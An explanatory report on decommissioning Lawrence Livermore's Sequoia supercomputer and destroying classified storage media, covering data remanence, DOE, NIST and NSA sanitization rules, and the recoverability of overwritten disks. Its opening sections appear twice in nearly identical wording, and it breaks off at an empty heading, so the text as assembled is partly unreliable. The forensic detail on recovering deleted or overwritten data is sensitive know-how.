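# Retiring classified supercomputers and destroying their storage media

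## What data a retired supercomputer still holds

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three United States laboratories that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, use some of the largest supercomputers in the world to process classified data for that work. The machines do not last long. Sequoia, a Lawrence Livermore system that topped the world supercomputer ranking in June 2012, ran for eight years before the laboratory shut it down on 31 January 2020 to make room for a successor (HPCwire, 2020). A shutdown leaves the laboratory with a couple of hundred tons of obsolete electronics, some of which still holds nuclear secrets. Staff must identify those components, destroy the data on them beyond recovery, and keep records that show they missed nothing.

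The classified data on these machines come from simulations of nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and since then the laboratories have relied heavily on computer models to judge whether aging warheads would still work. Designers had once expected to replace each weapon about every 25 years, but now the same weapons have to last much longer, according to McCoy, Clouse and Neely's *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, a history by three managers of Livermore's weapons computing. The codes calculate how material flows and how it behaves at extreme pressures and temperatures. Livermore also uses them for uncertainty quantification, which means running large suites of slightly different calculations to find out how much the differences matter (Johnston 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified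 work*). Data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are Restricted Data, a category that Congress created in 1946. Restricted Data are never automatically declassified, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, so a readable drive lost in 2020 could still be a security problem in 2050.

### Which parts keep data without power

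Memory is volatile if it loses its content when the power goes off, and non-volatile if it keeps it. The *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which the National Security Agency (NSA) issued for its staff and contractors, lists three types of parts that staff may sanitize just by cutting the power: dynamic RAM (DRAM), static RAM (SRAM) and volatile field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Some types of RAM are non-volatile, including magneto-resistive, ferroelectric and resistive RAM.

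Most of a supercomputer's bulk consists of compute nodes, which are small computers that each have one or more processors and their own memory. The main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the circuitry has to refresh every bit many times a second, and the content fades once the power stops. High-bandwidth memory, which many newer machines place beside the processor, consists of stacked DRAM chips and loses its content in the same way. NSA allows an hour for the content to fade, starting when staff have cut the power and removed any backup battery.

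Some machines also have a flash drive inside each node, where a job can put temporary files without sending them across the network. Flash memory stores data as charge trapped behind an insulator, and the charge can stay there for years without power. Staff therefore have to open any node with such a drive and treat it as a storage device. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2012) parts list for a Sequoia compute card has one processor chip and 72 memory chips, but no drive.

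Files that users want to keep go to the parallel file system, a large set of drives and servers that all the nodes share. The software, Lustre in Livermore's case, can split a big file into pieces and write them to many drives at once. Livermore needed this because it required at least 500 GB per second from Sequoia's file system, far more than a single drive can deliver. Most of the drives are hard disks, which record data as patterns of magnetized grains on a platter and retain it without power.

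The controllers in front of the disks can also hold data after the machine is unplugged. Each one in Sequoia's file system had 8 GB of battery-backed write cache, according to the vendor's proposal in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Design and Installation of Sequoia's 55PB Lustre+ZFS File System* (2012). The battery preserves the cached data through a power cut, so NSA's one-hour period begins only once the battery has been removed too.

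A supercomputer may share its file system with other machines. McCoy and colleagues recount that Livermore had planned a common file system for Sequoia and its other clusters, but partly backed away from the idea after setbacks in 2012 and 2013 and used separate file systems local to each computer. A laboratory that retires a computer can keep the disks of a shared file system in service, which delays their disposal by some years, while local disks are more likely to be retired with the computer.

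The archive behind the disks is mostly on magnetic tape, which is also non-volatile. Spectra Logic's *Lawrence Livermore deploys world's largest tape library from Spectra*, a vendor's case study and so partly an advertisement, gives the capacity of Livermore's tape library as up to 294 PB in 19,575 cartridge slots. Livermore's users generate 30 TB of data a day, much of it classified, and the laboratory has to store the classified part indefinitely. A smaller library nearby holds second copies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also lists disk arrays and "mover nodes" as parts of the archive. Mover nodes are servers that pass files back and forth, and they can have storage of their own.

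The laboratory has archived data since 1967 and changes its tape library only once in a decade or two. An archive therefore outlasts most of the computers that write to it, and its cartridges become due for disposal whenever staff copy the data to newer tape. The archive holds the results a laboratory wants to keep, so the laboratory can destroy every disk in a retired machine without losing them.

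A supercomputer can also hold data on the machines that support its compute nodes. Sequoia had 6 login nodes, where users prepared their jobs, 768 input/output nodes, which carried data between the compute nodes and the file system, and service nodes for administration. These ran full Linux, while the compute nodes ran a stripped-down operating system. Login and service nodes usually have ordinary drives that store user accounts, settings and logs of who ran what and when. Such logs are much less revealing than a weapon design, but NSA's definition of sanitization includes removing activity logs.

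Circuit boards carry small non-volatile chips that hold start-up code and settings. These chips do not normally hold user data, but it can be hard to be sure when a board has dozens of unfamiliar parts. NSA tells staff who cannot identify the memory in a device to ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists the volatile memories in the product.

### Data remanence, and why deletion leaves the data in place

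Data remanence is information that someone can still recover from a medium after deletion, erasure or loss of power. The term comes from magnetism. A 1985 Department of Defense guideline dealt with "magnetic remanence", and its replacement, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems*, widened the subject to computer memory and storage media in general. Definitions still differ on when remanence begins. The definition that NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces from a government glossary counts whatever is left in storage after processing ends and before anybody overwrites it or degausses it (erases it with a strong magnetic field). Wikipedia's *Data remanence* counts only what remains after somebody has tried to remove the data. The difference matters little for ordinary deletion, which both definitions cover, because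 the user has tried to remove the file and the drive still holds all of it.

A file system stores a file's content in blocks on the drive and keeps a separate index entry that records the file's name and points to those blocks. When a user deletes the file, the system removes the entry and marks the blocks as free. It doesn't overwrite the blocks, because that would take time and wouldn't benefit the user. Until new data overwrites the content, anyone who reads the drive block by block, without using the index, will find it. Reformatting a drive often only writes a new, empty index.

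The effect was stronger on Sequoia, whose file system ran on ZFS, storage software that works by copy-on-write. When a program changes part of a file, ZFS writes the new version to free space and leaves the old version in place until it reuses that space. So even overwriting a file, which replaces the content on simpler systems, left the earlier content on the disks for a while. ZFS can also take snapshots, which deliberately preserve old states of the file system, and it keeps several copies of its index data on different disks. Livermore picked ZFS partly because such features protect data against corruption, but they also increase the amount of data left on a retired machine.

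I would not rely much on splitting files across disks to protect their contents. Slides from Livermore (Morrone, 2013) show the disks in groups of ten under RAID 6, which uses two disks' worth of space in each group for parity (extra data from which the controller can rebuild the contents of any two failed disks). A thief with one disk would lack most of any large file, but could read the pieces on it unless they were encrypted, and a small file may fit inside a single piece.

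## What data a retired supercomputer still holds

The three laboratories that design and maintain United States nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use some of the world's largest supercomputers to process classified data for that work. The machines do not last long. Sequoia, a Lawrence Livermore system that topped the world ranking in June 2012, ran for eight years before the laboratory shut it down on 31 January 2020 to free the floor for a successor (HPCwire, 2020). A laboratory that retires such a machine is left with a couple of hundred tons of obsolete electronics, some of which still holds nuclear secrets. Staff must identify those components, destroy the data on them so that nobody can recover it, and keep records good enough to show that they missed nothing.

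The classified data on these machines come from simulations of nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing the weapons underground in 1992, and since then the laboratories have relied heavily on computer models to judge whether aging warheads would still work. McCoy, Clouse and Neely, three managers of Livermore's weapons computing, write in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* that designers once expected to replace each weapon about every 25 years; now the same weapons have to last much longer. The codes calculate how material flows and how it behaves at extreme pressures and temperatures. The laboratory also uses them for uncertainty quantification, which Johnston (2013), in *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*, describes as running large suites of calculations with small differences between them to find out how much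 those differences matter. Data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946. Restricted Data are never automatically declassified, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*. A readable drive lost in 2020 could therefore still be a security problem in 2050.

### Which parts keep data without power

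Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, while non-volatile memory keeps them. The *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which the National Security Agency (NSA) issued for its own staff and contractors, lists the parts that staff may sanitize just by cutting the power: dynamic RAM (DRAM), static RAM (SRAM) and volatile field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Some types of RAM are non-volatile, including magneto-resistive, ferroelectric and resistive RAM.

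Most of a supercomputer's bulk consists of compute nodes, which are small computers with one or more processors and their own memory. The main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the circuitry has to refresh every bit many times a second, and the content fades once the power stops. High-bandwidth memory, which many newer machines place right beside the processor, is made of stacked DRAM chips and loses its content in the same way. NSA allows an hour for the content to fade, starting when staff have cut the power and removed any backup battery.

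Some machines also have a flash drive inside each node, where jobs can store temporary files without sending them across the network. Flash memory stores data as charge trapped behind an insulator, and the charge can stay there for years without power, so staff have to treat a node with such a drive as a storage device. Sequoia's nodes were simpler, and the parts list that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2012) gave for a compute card includes one processor chip and 72 memory chips but no drive.

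Files that users want to keep go to the parallel file system, a large set of drives and servers that all the nodes share. Its software, Lustre in Livermore's case, can split a big file into pieces and write them to many drives at the same time. Livermore required at least 500 GB per second from Sequoia's file system, far more than a single drive can deliver. Most of the drives are hard disks, which record data as patterns of magnetized grains on a platter that remain without power.

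Each disk controller in Sequoia's file system had 8 GB of battery-backed write cache, according to the vendor's proposal in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Design and Installation of Sequoia's 55PB Lustre+ZFS File System* (2012). The battery is meant to preserve data through a power cut, so unplugging the controller does not empty the cache.

A supercomputer may share its file system with other machines. McCoy and colleagues recount that Livermore had planned a common file system for Sequoia and its other clusters, then partly backed away from the idea after setbacks in 2012 and 2013 and worked with separate file systems local to each computer. A laboratory that retires a computer can keep the disks of a shared file system in service, which delays their disposal, whereas local disks are more likely to be retired with the computer.

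The archive behind the disks is mostly on magnetic tape, which is also non-volatile. Spectra Logic's *Lawrence Livermore deploys world's largest tape library from Spectra*, a vendor's case study and so partly an advertisement, gives the capacity of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's library as up to 294 PB in 19,575 cartridge slots. The laboratory's users generate 30 TB of data a day, much of it classified material that must be stored indefinitely. A smaller library nearby holds second copies. The laboratory also lists disk arrays as part of the archive, along with "mover nodes", the servers that pass files back and forth, which can have their own storage.

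The laboratory has archived data since 1967 and changes its tape library only once every decade or two. An archive like this outlasts most of the computers that write to it. Its cartridges come up for disposal when staff copy the data to newer tape, rather than when a computer is retired. A laboratory can also destroy every disk in a retired machine without losing the results it wanted to keep, because they are in the archive.

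A supercomputer's support nodes can also hold data. Sequoia had 6 login nodes, where users prepared their jobs, and 768 input/output nodes, which carried data between the compute nodes and the file system. It also had service nodes for administration. These all ran full Linux, while the compute nodes ran a stripped-down operating system. Login and service nodes usually have ordinary drives that store user accounts, settings and logs of who ran what and when. A log is much less revealing than a weapon design, but NSA's definition of sanitization includes removing activity logs.

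Circuit boards carry small non-volatile chips that hold start-up code and settings. These chips do not normally hold user data, but it can be hard to be certain when a board has dozens of unfamiliar parts. NSA tells staff who cannot identify the memory in a device to ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists the volatile memories in the product.

### Data remanence, and why deletion leaves the data in place

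Data remanence is information that someone can still recover from a medium after deletion, erasure or loss of power. A 1985 Department of Defense guideline dealt with "magnetic remanence", and its replacement, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems*, covered computer memory as well as storage media. Definitions still differ on when remanence begins. NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces a government glossary definition that counts whatever is left in storage after processing ends and before it is overwritten or degaussed (erased with a strong magnetic field). Wikipedia's *Data remanence* uses the term for what remains after somebody has tried to remove the data. The difference matters little for ordinary deletion, because the user has tried to remove the file and all of it is still on the drive.

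A deleted file's content stays on the drive until new data happen to overwrite it. The file system stores the content in blocks and keeps a separate index entry that records the file's name and points to those blocks. When a user deletes the file, the file system removes the entry and marks the blocks as free, but it doesn't overwrite them because that would take time without benefiting the user. Anyone who reads the drive block by block, without using the index, can still find the content. Reformatting a drive often only writes a new, empty index.

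Sequoia kept even more old data because its file system ran on ZFS, storage software that uses copy-on-write. When a program changes part of a file, ZFS writes the new version to free space and leaves the old version in place until it reuses that space. Overwriting a file, which replaces the content on simpler systems, could therefore leave the earlier content on Sequoia's disks. ZFS can also take snapshots, which deliberately preserve old states of the file system, and it keeps several copies of its index data on different disks. Livermore chose ZFS partly because it protects data against corruption, but these features also increase the amount of data left on a retired computer.

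Splitting files across disks gives only partial protection. Slides from Livermore (Morrone, 2013) show the disks in groups of ten under RAID 6, which uses two disks' worth of space in each group for parity (extra data from which the controller can rebuild any two failed disks). A thief with one disk would lack most of any large file, but the pieces on that disk are readable unless they are encrypted, and a small file may fit inside a single piece.

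### Sequoia's inventory

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 98,304 nodes for Sequoia, with 16 GB of memory each:

98,304 × 16 GB = 1,572,864 GB, or about 1.57 PB.

(The laboratory counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than decimal ones. In strictly decimal units the total is 1.69 PB, and in binary units it is exactly 1.5, which is why published figures vary.)

The file system had 384 disk enclosures with 60 drives each, or 23,040 drives in total. *Lessons and Observations of a Large Filesystem* (Dilmore, 2013) gives the same count from NetApp, which made the enclosures. At 3 TB per drive, the total capacity was 69 PB. Sequoia's disk storage is usually given as 55 PB, the space available to users after parity used two disks in every ten. The 69 PB figure is the relevant one for disposal, because the controllers compute parity from users' data and a parity block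 can help to reconstruct that data.

| Part of Sequoia | Quantity | Total capacity | Keeps data without power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-node memory (DRAM) | 98,304 nodes, 16 GB each | 1.57 PB | No |
| Memory of the storage servers (DRAM) | 768 servers, 64 GB each | 49 TB | No |
| Write cache of the disk controllers | 768 controllers, 8 GB each | 6 TB | Until the battery runs down |
| Hard disks | 23,040 drives, 3 TB each | 69 PB (55 PB usable) | Yes |
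| Solid-state drives for the file index | 40 drives, 1 TB each | 40 TB | Yes |

The 96 compute racks held 1.57 PB in memory, which was lost soon after the power was turned off. The disposal problem was the hard disks in 48 other racks, each of which held 480. One of these disks fits in a coat pocket and can store as much data as the memory of 187 nodes.

The 40 solid-state drives have less than a thousandth of the disks' capacity, but they matter because they held the index, which contained the names of the files and the information needed to find their pieces. File names alone can be revealing, and someone who had both the index and the disks could put files back together much more easily. The login and service nodes also contain some drives, and the boards contain firmware chips, but the capacity of both is tiny compared with that of the disks.

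An inventory at shutdown also leaves out drives removed earlier. Livermore replaced disks in the file system during testing in spring 2012, before Sequoia took on classified work, and Dilmore listed component failures among the things operators have to monitor continually. Over eight years, many disks in a set of 23,000 will fail, and any that failed during classified service also held data.

### Checkpoints and model weights

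Volatile memory matters for disposal indirectly, because programs copy its contents to disk. A simulation can occupy thousands of nodes for days, and the failure of one node may end the run, so the code regularly saves the values it needs to restart. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. The practice is old, and McCoy and colleagues mention the operators who used to hang tapes at Livermore for "calculation restarts". Sequoia's disks had room for about 35 copies of its entire memory. Data from a weapons code's memory may therefore remain on the disks for years, even if the user deleted the checkpoint soon after it was made.

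Training an AI model produces checkpoint files, as running a weapons code does. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who obtains them and a description of the model's structure can run the model. A training checkpoint contains the weights at the time it was saved and usually also the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts them. Deleting either kind of checkpoint removes its index entry but leaves the numbers on the disk.

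## Clearing, sanitization, destruction and declassification

Laboratory staff can deal with leftover data in four ways, and their choice determines where the drive may go next. Clearing removes the data well enough that the drive's next user can't recover them with ordinary software. A cleared drive stays classified, but it may move to another system at the same or a higher classification level. Sanitization removes the data so that no known technique can recover them, even in a laboratory. Destruction physically wrecks the medium. Administrative declassification is the owner's decision that the remains of a sanitized device count as unclassified, which allows them to go to a recycler.

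Clearing and sanitization protect a drive against different levels of attack. In *Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Disks*, a guide written at Livermore, Orvis (2005) distinguishes keyboard attacks from laboratory attacks. In a keyboard attack, someone uses the computer normally and runs a program that restores deleted files. In a laboratory attack, someone takes the drive apart and examines it with special equipment. Clearing only has to defeat a keyboard attack, while sanitization should defeat all but the most intense laboratory attack.

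Orvis took the laboratory attack seriously because overwriting can leave faint traces of older data. He wrote that a 1 recorded over a 0 has a value of about 0.95, while a 1 recorded over another 1 has a value of about 1.05. The drive's electronics read both as 1, but an analyst with an oscilloscope might detect the difference. Concern about this kind of recovery shaped the rules, though it has since become harder because manufacturers pack bits much more densely.

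### The same words in different rulebooks

The Department of Energy's *Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Information System Storage Media* (2004), a notice that applied to all three weapons laboratories, distinguished clearing from sanitization. Staff cleared a drive if its next environment would still protect the old data adequately, and sanitized it otherwise.

The Department of Energy (DOE) *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008) made sanitization a general term that covered clearing, purging and destruction. DOE took these categories, which NIST calls clear, purge and destroy, from NIST's guideline on media sanitization, Special Publication 800-88, published in 2006 and last revised in 2025. Purging prevents a laboratory attack from recovering the data, so it corresponds roughly to what DOE had called sanitization in 2004.

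The 2008 definition of sanitization was slightly inconsistent because it described sanitized data as unrecoverable "by both ordinary and extraordinary means" but also covered clearing, which protects only against a keyboard attack. A technician told in 2009 that a drive had been sanitized would have had to check the paperwork to see which procedure had been used before deciding what to do with the drive.

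NSA's 2026 manual defines sanitization more narrowly, as a process that leaves a device no longer working. The manual has no category for clearing because it covers only devices bound for disposal or recycling. Taken literally, the definition excludes NSA's own procedure for DRAM, which still works after staff sanitize it by cutting the power.

NSA also uses "destroy" in an unusual way. In its tables, the word means processing the residue as unclassified material after staff have ground up or burned the device. Under DOE's 2004 notice, staff sanitized a drive before destroying it.

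| Rulebook | Protects against recovery software | Protects against a laboratory | Physically wrecks the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 2004 | Clearing | Sanitization | Destruction |
| Department of Energy, 2008 | Clearing, a type of sanitization | Purging, a type of sanitization | Destruction, a type of sanitization |
| NIST | Clear | Purge | Destroy |
| NSA, 2026 | No term | Sanitization | Sanitization |

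### Administrative declassification

After staff degauss and bend a hard disk, someone still has to decide when to stop guarding it, and NSA makes this decision a separate step. Its staff remove the labels, sanitize the device (in bulk with others where feasible, so that the debris mixes), and verify and review the remains. The owner then weighs the risk and decides whether to downgrade them. Staff may release the remains afterwards unless a security officer objects. NSA staff also ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether a device has historical value.

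The decision to declassify a storage device applies to its remains and doesn't change the status of the information. If Livermore grinds up and declassifies a disk that held the results of a weapon simulation, while the tape archive holds another copy, the disk's remains become unclassified but the results are still Restricted Data. NSA warns in its glossary that this use of "declassification" has no connection with the term's use in the executive order on classified information.

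Since the decision depends on the owner's view of the risk, two owners could reasonably disagree about identical debris. NSA refers people outside the agency to their local security office for the procedure. Neither DOE's 2004 notice nor its 2008 manual includes a comparable step.

### What DOE allowed in 2004

The 2004 notice, which DOE has long since replaced, shows unusually clearly how much the department trusted overwriting. Under the approved method, software overwrote every location on the drive three times, first with one character, then with that character's complement (every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0), and finally with a random character. DOE's example was 00110101, then 11001010, then 10101101.

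For a fixed hard disk, the same three passes could count as either clearing or sanitization, which is odd if the two are supposed to defeat different attacks. In practice, the difference was mostly in where the drive could go and which approvals it needed. The distinction mattered more for other media, such as floppy disks. Staff could clear a floppy by overwriting it, but DOE authorized no way to sanitize one, so a floppy that had held classified data could never move to an unclassified system.

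A classified hard disk could move to an unclassified system if it stayed within the same security area. Local managers first had to determine that they no longer needed it for classified work, then carry out formal risk and cost analyses. The head of the relevant part of DOE had to approve the result. The overwriting software had to report any bad sectors it couldn't overwrite, and a security officer had to check that it had overwritten all the classified data. Staff then conspicuously marked the disk as having once held classified information.

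DOE accepted overwriting for drives that stayed in the controlled area, but required drives to be destroyed before they left it, even if they had been thoroughly overwritten. The rule makes sense if the concern was laboratory attacks, in which someone takes a disk apart and examines its surface. An employee in a guarded building has little opportunity to do that, whereas someone who buys the disk as surplus can take as long as they like.

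Permission to reuse drives may not have saved much money. Orvis pointed out that a new drive could cost less than clearing and checking an old one. Livermore went beyond DOE's minimum by degaussing every drive that left the site as salvage, including drives that had never held classified data.

The notice did not cover two especially restricted kinds of material: Special Access Programs, which limit access more tightly than a normal clearance does, and Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods. Orvis told Livermore staff that such programs generally do not let anyone reuse their disks in another program.

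### The orders that replaced the notice

The notice had a printed expiry date of 19 February 2005, but Orvis was still treating it as current that March. In June 2005 the Department of Energy issued a manual on the same subject, *Clearing, Sanitization, and Destruction of Information System Storage Media*. In October 2007 its chief information officer added a set of requirements, *Media Clearing, Purging, and Destruction*, whose title uses NIST's term "purging" instead of "sanitizing". The Media Sanitization Manual followed in December 2008.

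That manual kept the main restriction from 2004. Staff could purge a classified drive and reuse it inside DOE, but they could not sell it, donate it or otherwise release it. They had to track the drive until they destroyed it, and destroy it immediately if it had bad sectors they couldn't purge. But DOE changed the overwriting pattern to two passes of pseudorandom data followed by one pass of a known pattern.

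In May 2011 the Department of Energy (2011) replaced the manual and several others with Order 205.1B, a general cybersecurity order. Order 205.1C replaced that order in 2019 (Department of Energy, 2019), and Order 205.1D, approved on 30 April 2024, replaced Order 205.1C (Department of Energy, 2024). As of November 2025, the department's page for Order 205.1D did not mark it as archived.

Unlike the older documents, DOE Order 205.1D has no list of storage media and no overwriting procedure. It sets general goals and leaves much of the detail to plans that each part of the department writes for itself, so it doesn't explain how to dispose of a hard disk.

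The weapons laboratories also answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside DOE that runs the nuclear weapons program. By law, NNSA's administrator may set policies for the agency unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. NNSA issued its own sanitization policy, *Clearing, Sanitizing, and Destroying Information System Storage Media*, in August 2006. It replaced that policy with a general cybersecurity policy in May 2008, a few months before DOE published its manual.

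The current version of that general policy is NNSA's *Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (Supplemental Directive 205.1, 2017). NNSA still listed it as current in September 2025. It supplements Order 205.1B, which DOE has since replaced twice, so the two agencies' rules don't fully match.

The contractor that operates a laboratory may still have to follow a manual that DOE cancelled years ago, because DOE directives bind contractors through their contracts. When DOE cancels a directive, the requirements already in a contract remain in force until somebody changes the contract.

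### How NSA guidance reaches a weapons laboratory

NSA's manual directly binds only NSA's own staff and contractors. NSA tells other government contractors to follow the agency that oversees their security, which for the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia is DOE.

The Department of Energy explains that, under Order 205.1D, all of its classified systems are national security systems and must comply with the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems. This interagency body sets rules for the government's most sensitive computers. The order applies to the laboratories through the Contractor Requirements Document, an attachment that contracting officers put into the laboratories' contracts.

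The committee's Instruction 4004.1, from 2008, covers the destruction of classified material. The order lists it as a reference, and NSA cites it as one of the authorities for the 2026 manual. A laboratory that has to comply with the instruction therefore has a strong reason to follow NSA's procedures. However, the manual is guidance on how to fulfil a legal duty that comes from DOE's contract and the committee's rules.

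NSA's lists of approved equipment are probably more binding than its manual. In 2008, DOE said staff "may" consult NSA's manual as a supplement but required any degausser they used to be on NSA's list. A broader rule in a Defense Department checklist, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), requires that from 1 January 2011 onward classified information be destroyed only with equipment on an NSA list.

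That rule probably derives from 32 CFR part 2001, the government-wide regulation on classified information. If so, it also applies to the Department of Energy (DOE), because the department's *Classified Matter Protection and Control* (2017) lists the regulation among the rules that DOE headquarters implements. For Restricted Data, laboratories must also follow DOE's information security order, 471.6.

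NSA's director is the National Manager for national security systems and can issue directives about them that DOE must obey. However, NSA did not issue the sanitization manual as such a directive.

Under Order 205.1D, DOE and the contractor review new or changed outside rules, such as a new edition of NSA's manual, before compliance becomes mandatory. DOE also allows requests for exemptions from the committee's requirements. A laboratory such as Livermore could therefore differ from the February 2026 manual for some time without breaking any rule.

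### A drive that moves between two equally classified systems

Suppose a laboratory wants to move a hard disk from one classified computer to another at the same level. Everyone who will use the second computer has the right clearance, but access to classified information also requires a need to know, and they may not have one for what was on the first computer.

Under the 2004 notice, staff only had to clear the disk before installing it in the second computer. They overwrote it three times and recorded what they had done. They then had to keep protecting it at the highest level of any data it had ever held, so a disk that had held Secret data remained Secret after it was overwritten. This protection made it acceptable that a laboratory attack might still recover some data.

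DOE's 2008 manual led to much the same treatment but now classed it as a kind of sanitization. This change of name could cause mistakes if two offices use different manuals. An instruction to "sanitize" a disk could mean overwriting it under DOE's 2008 manual, but a technician who followed NSA's manual would degauss the disk and bend its platters. The laboratory would lose a usable disk, which is a small expense. It would be worse if someone heard that a disk had been through "sanitization", assumed NSA's meaning, and released it when staff had only cleared it.

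### An unclassified drive with classified data on it

Contamination is a different problem because the drive starts out unclassified. An employee might find classified information in an email attachment, or type some into an ordinary office computer by mistake. If every such accident made the whole drive classified, an office could have to take a file server out of service because of one sentence.

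DOE's 2004 notice had an exception for small amounts. If a fixed drive held less than 20 kB of classified data, and this was also less than 0.01 percent of the drive's capacity, staff could overwrite only the affected areas and return the drive to unclassified use. For a drive of capacity C, the limit was therefore

the smaller of 20 kB and 0.0001 × C.

The two limits are equal at a capacity of 200 MB (20 kB ÷ 0.0001). On a 100 MB drive, the percentage limit applies and allows just under 10 kB. Above 200 MB, 0.01 percent is more than 20 kB, so the fixed limit applies. Nearly every hard disk on sale in 2004 was far larger than that, so the percentage limit had almost no practical effect. For one of Sequoia's 3 TB disks, it would have been 300 MB, or 15,000 times the fixed limit.

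Staff counted only the classified content. Orvis explained that if an otherwise unclassified document had one classified sentence in it, they counted only the length of that sentence. They could treat each character, including spaces, as one byte, which makes 20 kB about 3,300 English words.

However, they had to count every copy on the drive toward the limit, and an ordinary office computer makes many. Orvis followed a classified email attachment through a mail program and a word processor and counted up to twelve places where its text might end up, including temporary files, the search index and the file a laptop writes when it hibernates. If all twelve held the complete text, the limit for a single passage would fall to about 1,670 characters (20,000 ÷ 12), or roughly 280 words. Editing the file could create more copies, so Orvis told staff not to open it in a word processor, even to delete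 the classified part.

Once the total went over the limit, the drive became classified at the level of the data on it. Staff could still overwrite the whole drive and use it for unclassified work in a controlled area, but they had to destroy it before it left that area. A few hundred extra characters could therefore mean that the laboratory had to track a drive until it was destroyed.

The limit is hard to justify by the harm a leak could do, because a few numbers about a weapon could matter more than many pages of routine classified text and would take up far less than 20 kB. It makes more sense as an estimate of the chance of recovery. Someone who obtained the drive would be looking for traces of a short passage that staff had already overwritten, and probably wouldn't know the passage had ever been there.

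Orvis described a further exception for large file and mail servers. With special approval, staff could return such a server to unclassified service even if the contamination exceeded 0.01 percent of its capacity. He argued that new files would soon overwrite the affected area many times and that RAID systems spread each file across many disks, though this spreading does little to protect a short document.

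DOE dropped the small-contamination rule in its 2008 manual. Taken literally, the manual treated an office drive with one stray classified sentence the same as a drive from a weapons computer. Staff had to overwrite the whole drive before reusing it for unclassified work, and eventually had to destroy it. Managers could grant exemptions for up to three years at a time. The current order, 205.1D, has no 20 kB limit either. It requires laboratories to report any loss or unauthorized disclosure of classified information to NNSA's incident response center, however small the amount.

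## Destroying hard disks, tapes and flash storage

A laboratory has to destroy a classified drive with a method that suits the medium. A magnet strong enough to erase a hard disk has no effect on a flash chip, and a furnace hot enough for a flash chip may be too cool for a disk. NSA's 2026 manual therefore sets separate methods for each medium. Those for disks, tapes and flash all use magnetism, force or heat. The manual does not include overwriting for these media, although DOE long accepted it for drives that stayed on its own sites.

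### Whether anyone can read overwritten data

A hard disk's write head records data by magnetizing small patches of grains in the platter's magnetic film in one direction or the other. As the patches pass under the read head, it senses the boundaries where the direction changes, and the drive's electronics turn the pattern of boundaries into bits. The drive overwrites data by magnetizing the same patches again.

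The second write may not fully erase the first. The head can pass slightly to one side of its earlier path and leave a strip of the old pattern along the edge of the track. The new signal may also vary a little with what was there before, as Orvis described. In a newsletter, Crawford (2021) recounts an early demonstration from Venugopal Veeravalli's 1987 master's thesis. Veeravalli connected a magnetic read head to a spectrum analyzer, which measures a signal's strength at each frequency. After a great deal of mathematics, Veeravalli could reconstruct the contents of an erased disk with some confidence.

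Gutmann's 1996 paper, *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, is the best-known source of the claim that supposedly erased data can be recovered. It described recovery methods and proposed schemes to make recovery much harder, including one that overwrote the data 35 times. Gutmann relied partly on the magnetic force microscope, which moves a tiny magnetic tip across a surface and maps the field above it. The map lets an analyst study the edges of a track, which the drive's own head ignores.

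Later tests mostly contradicted him. In a study published in December 2008, Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar used magnetic force microscopy on 17 drives of various ages and makes. They found a good chance of recovering any single overwritten bit, but a negligible chance of recovering a useful amount of data. Wright summarized the study in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, on the website of SANS, a security training company.

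Those two findings are compatible because errors accumulate. Suppose an analyst reads each old bit correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all eight bits of a character right is then p⁸. If p is 0.55, slightly better than a coin toss, the chance is

0.55⁸ ≈ 0.008,

so fewer than one character in a hundred comes out right. (Pure guessing would manage 0.4 percent.) If p were 0.9, the figure would be 43 percent, and a patient reader could probably make out parts of a text. The dispute is therefore mainly about how high p is on a real drive.

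The chance of recovering overwritten data has probably fallen as manufacturers have packed bits more tightly. TechRepublic's *Disk wiping and data forensics* quotes Gutmann's later advice to use the newest and densest storage available, because shrinking dimensions make recovery harder. In its 2006 guideline, quoted in *More on the recoverability of overwritten data*, NIST accepted a single overwrite as protection against laboratory attack for ATA disks (the usual type in personal computers) made after 2001 and larger than 15 GB. In 2014 NIST wrote, slightly more cautiously, that one pass "typically hinders" recovery with state-of-the-art techniques.

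Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that, as far as they knew from working closely with several government agencies, nobody had publicly demonstrated bulk recovery of data from an overwritten hard disk. They added that someone might have done it in secret.

I think one complete overwrite is enough for ordinary data on a modern disk, and 35 are a waste of time. But a complete overwrite is hard to achieve. A drive stops using sectors that go bad, and Wei and colleagues note that overwriting may miss them. A failed drive may not accept any commands. Overwriting is also slow. One pass over a 3 TB disk like Sequoia's takes about five and a half hours at 150 MB per second, while degaussing takes seconds. A laboratory that has already decided not to reuse a disk gains little from overwriting it.

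### Degaussing a disk and bending its platters

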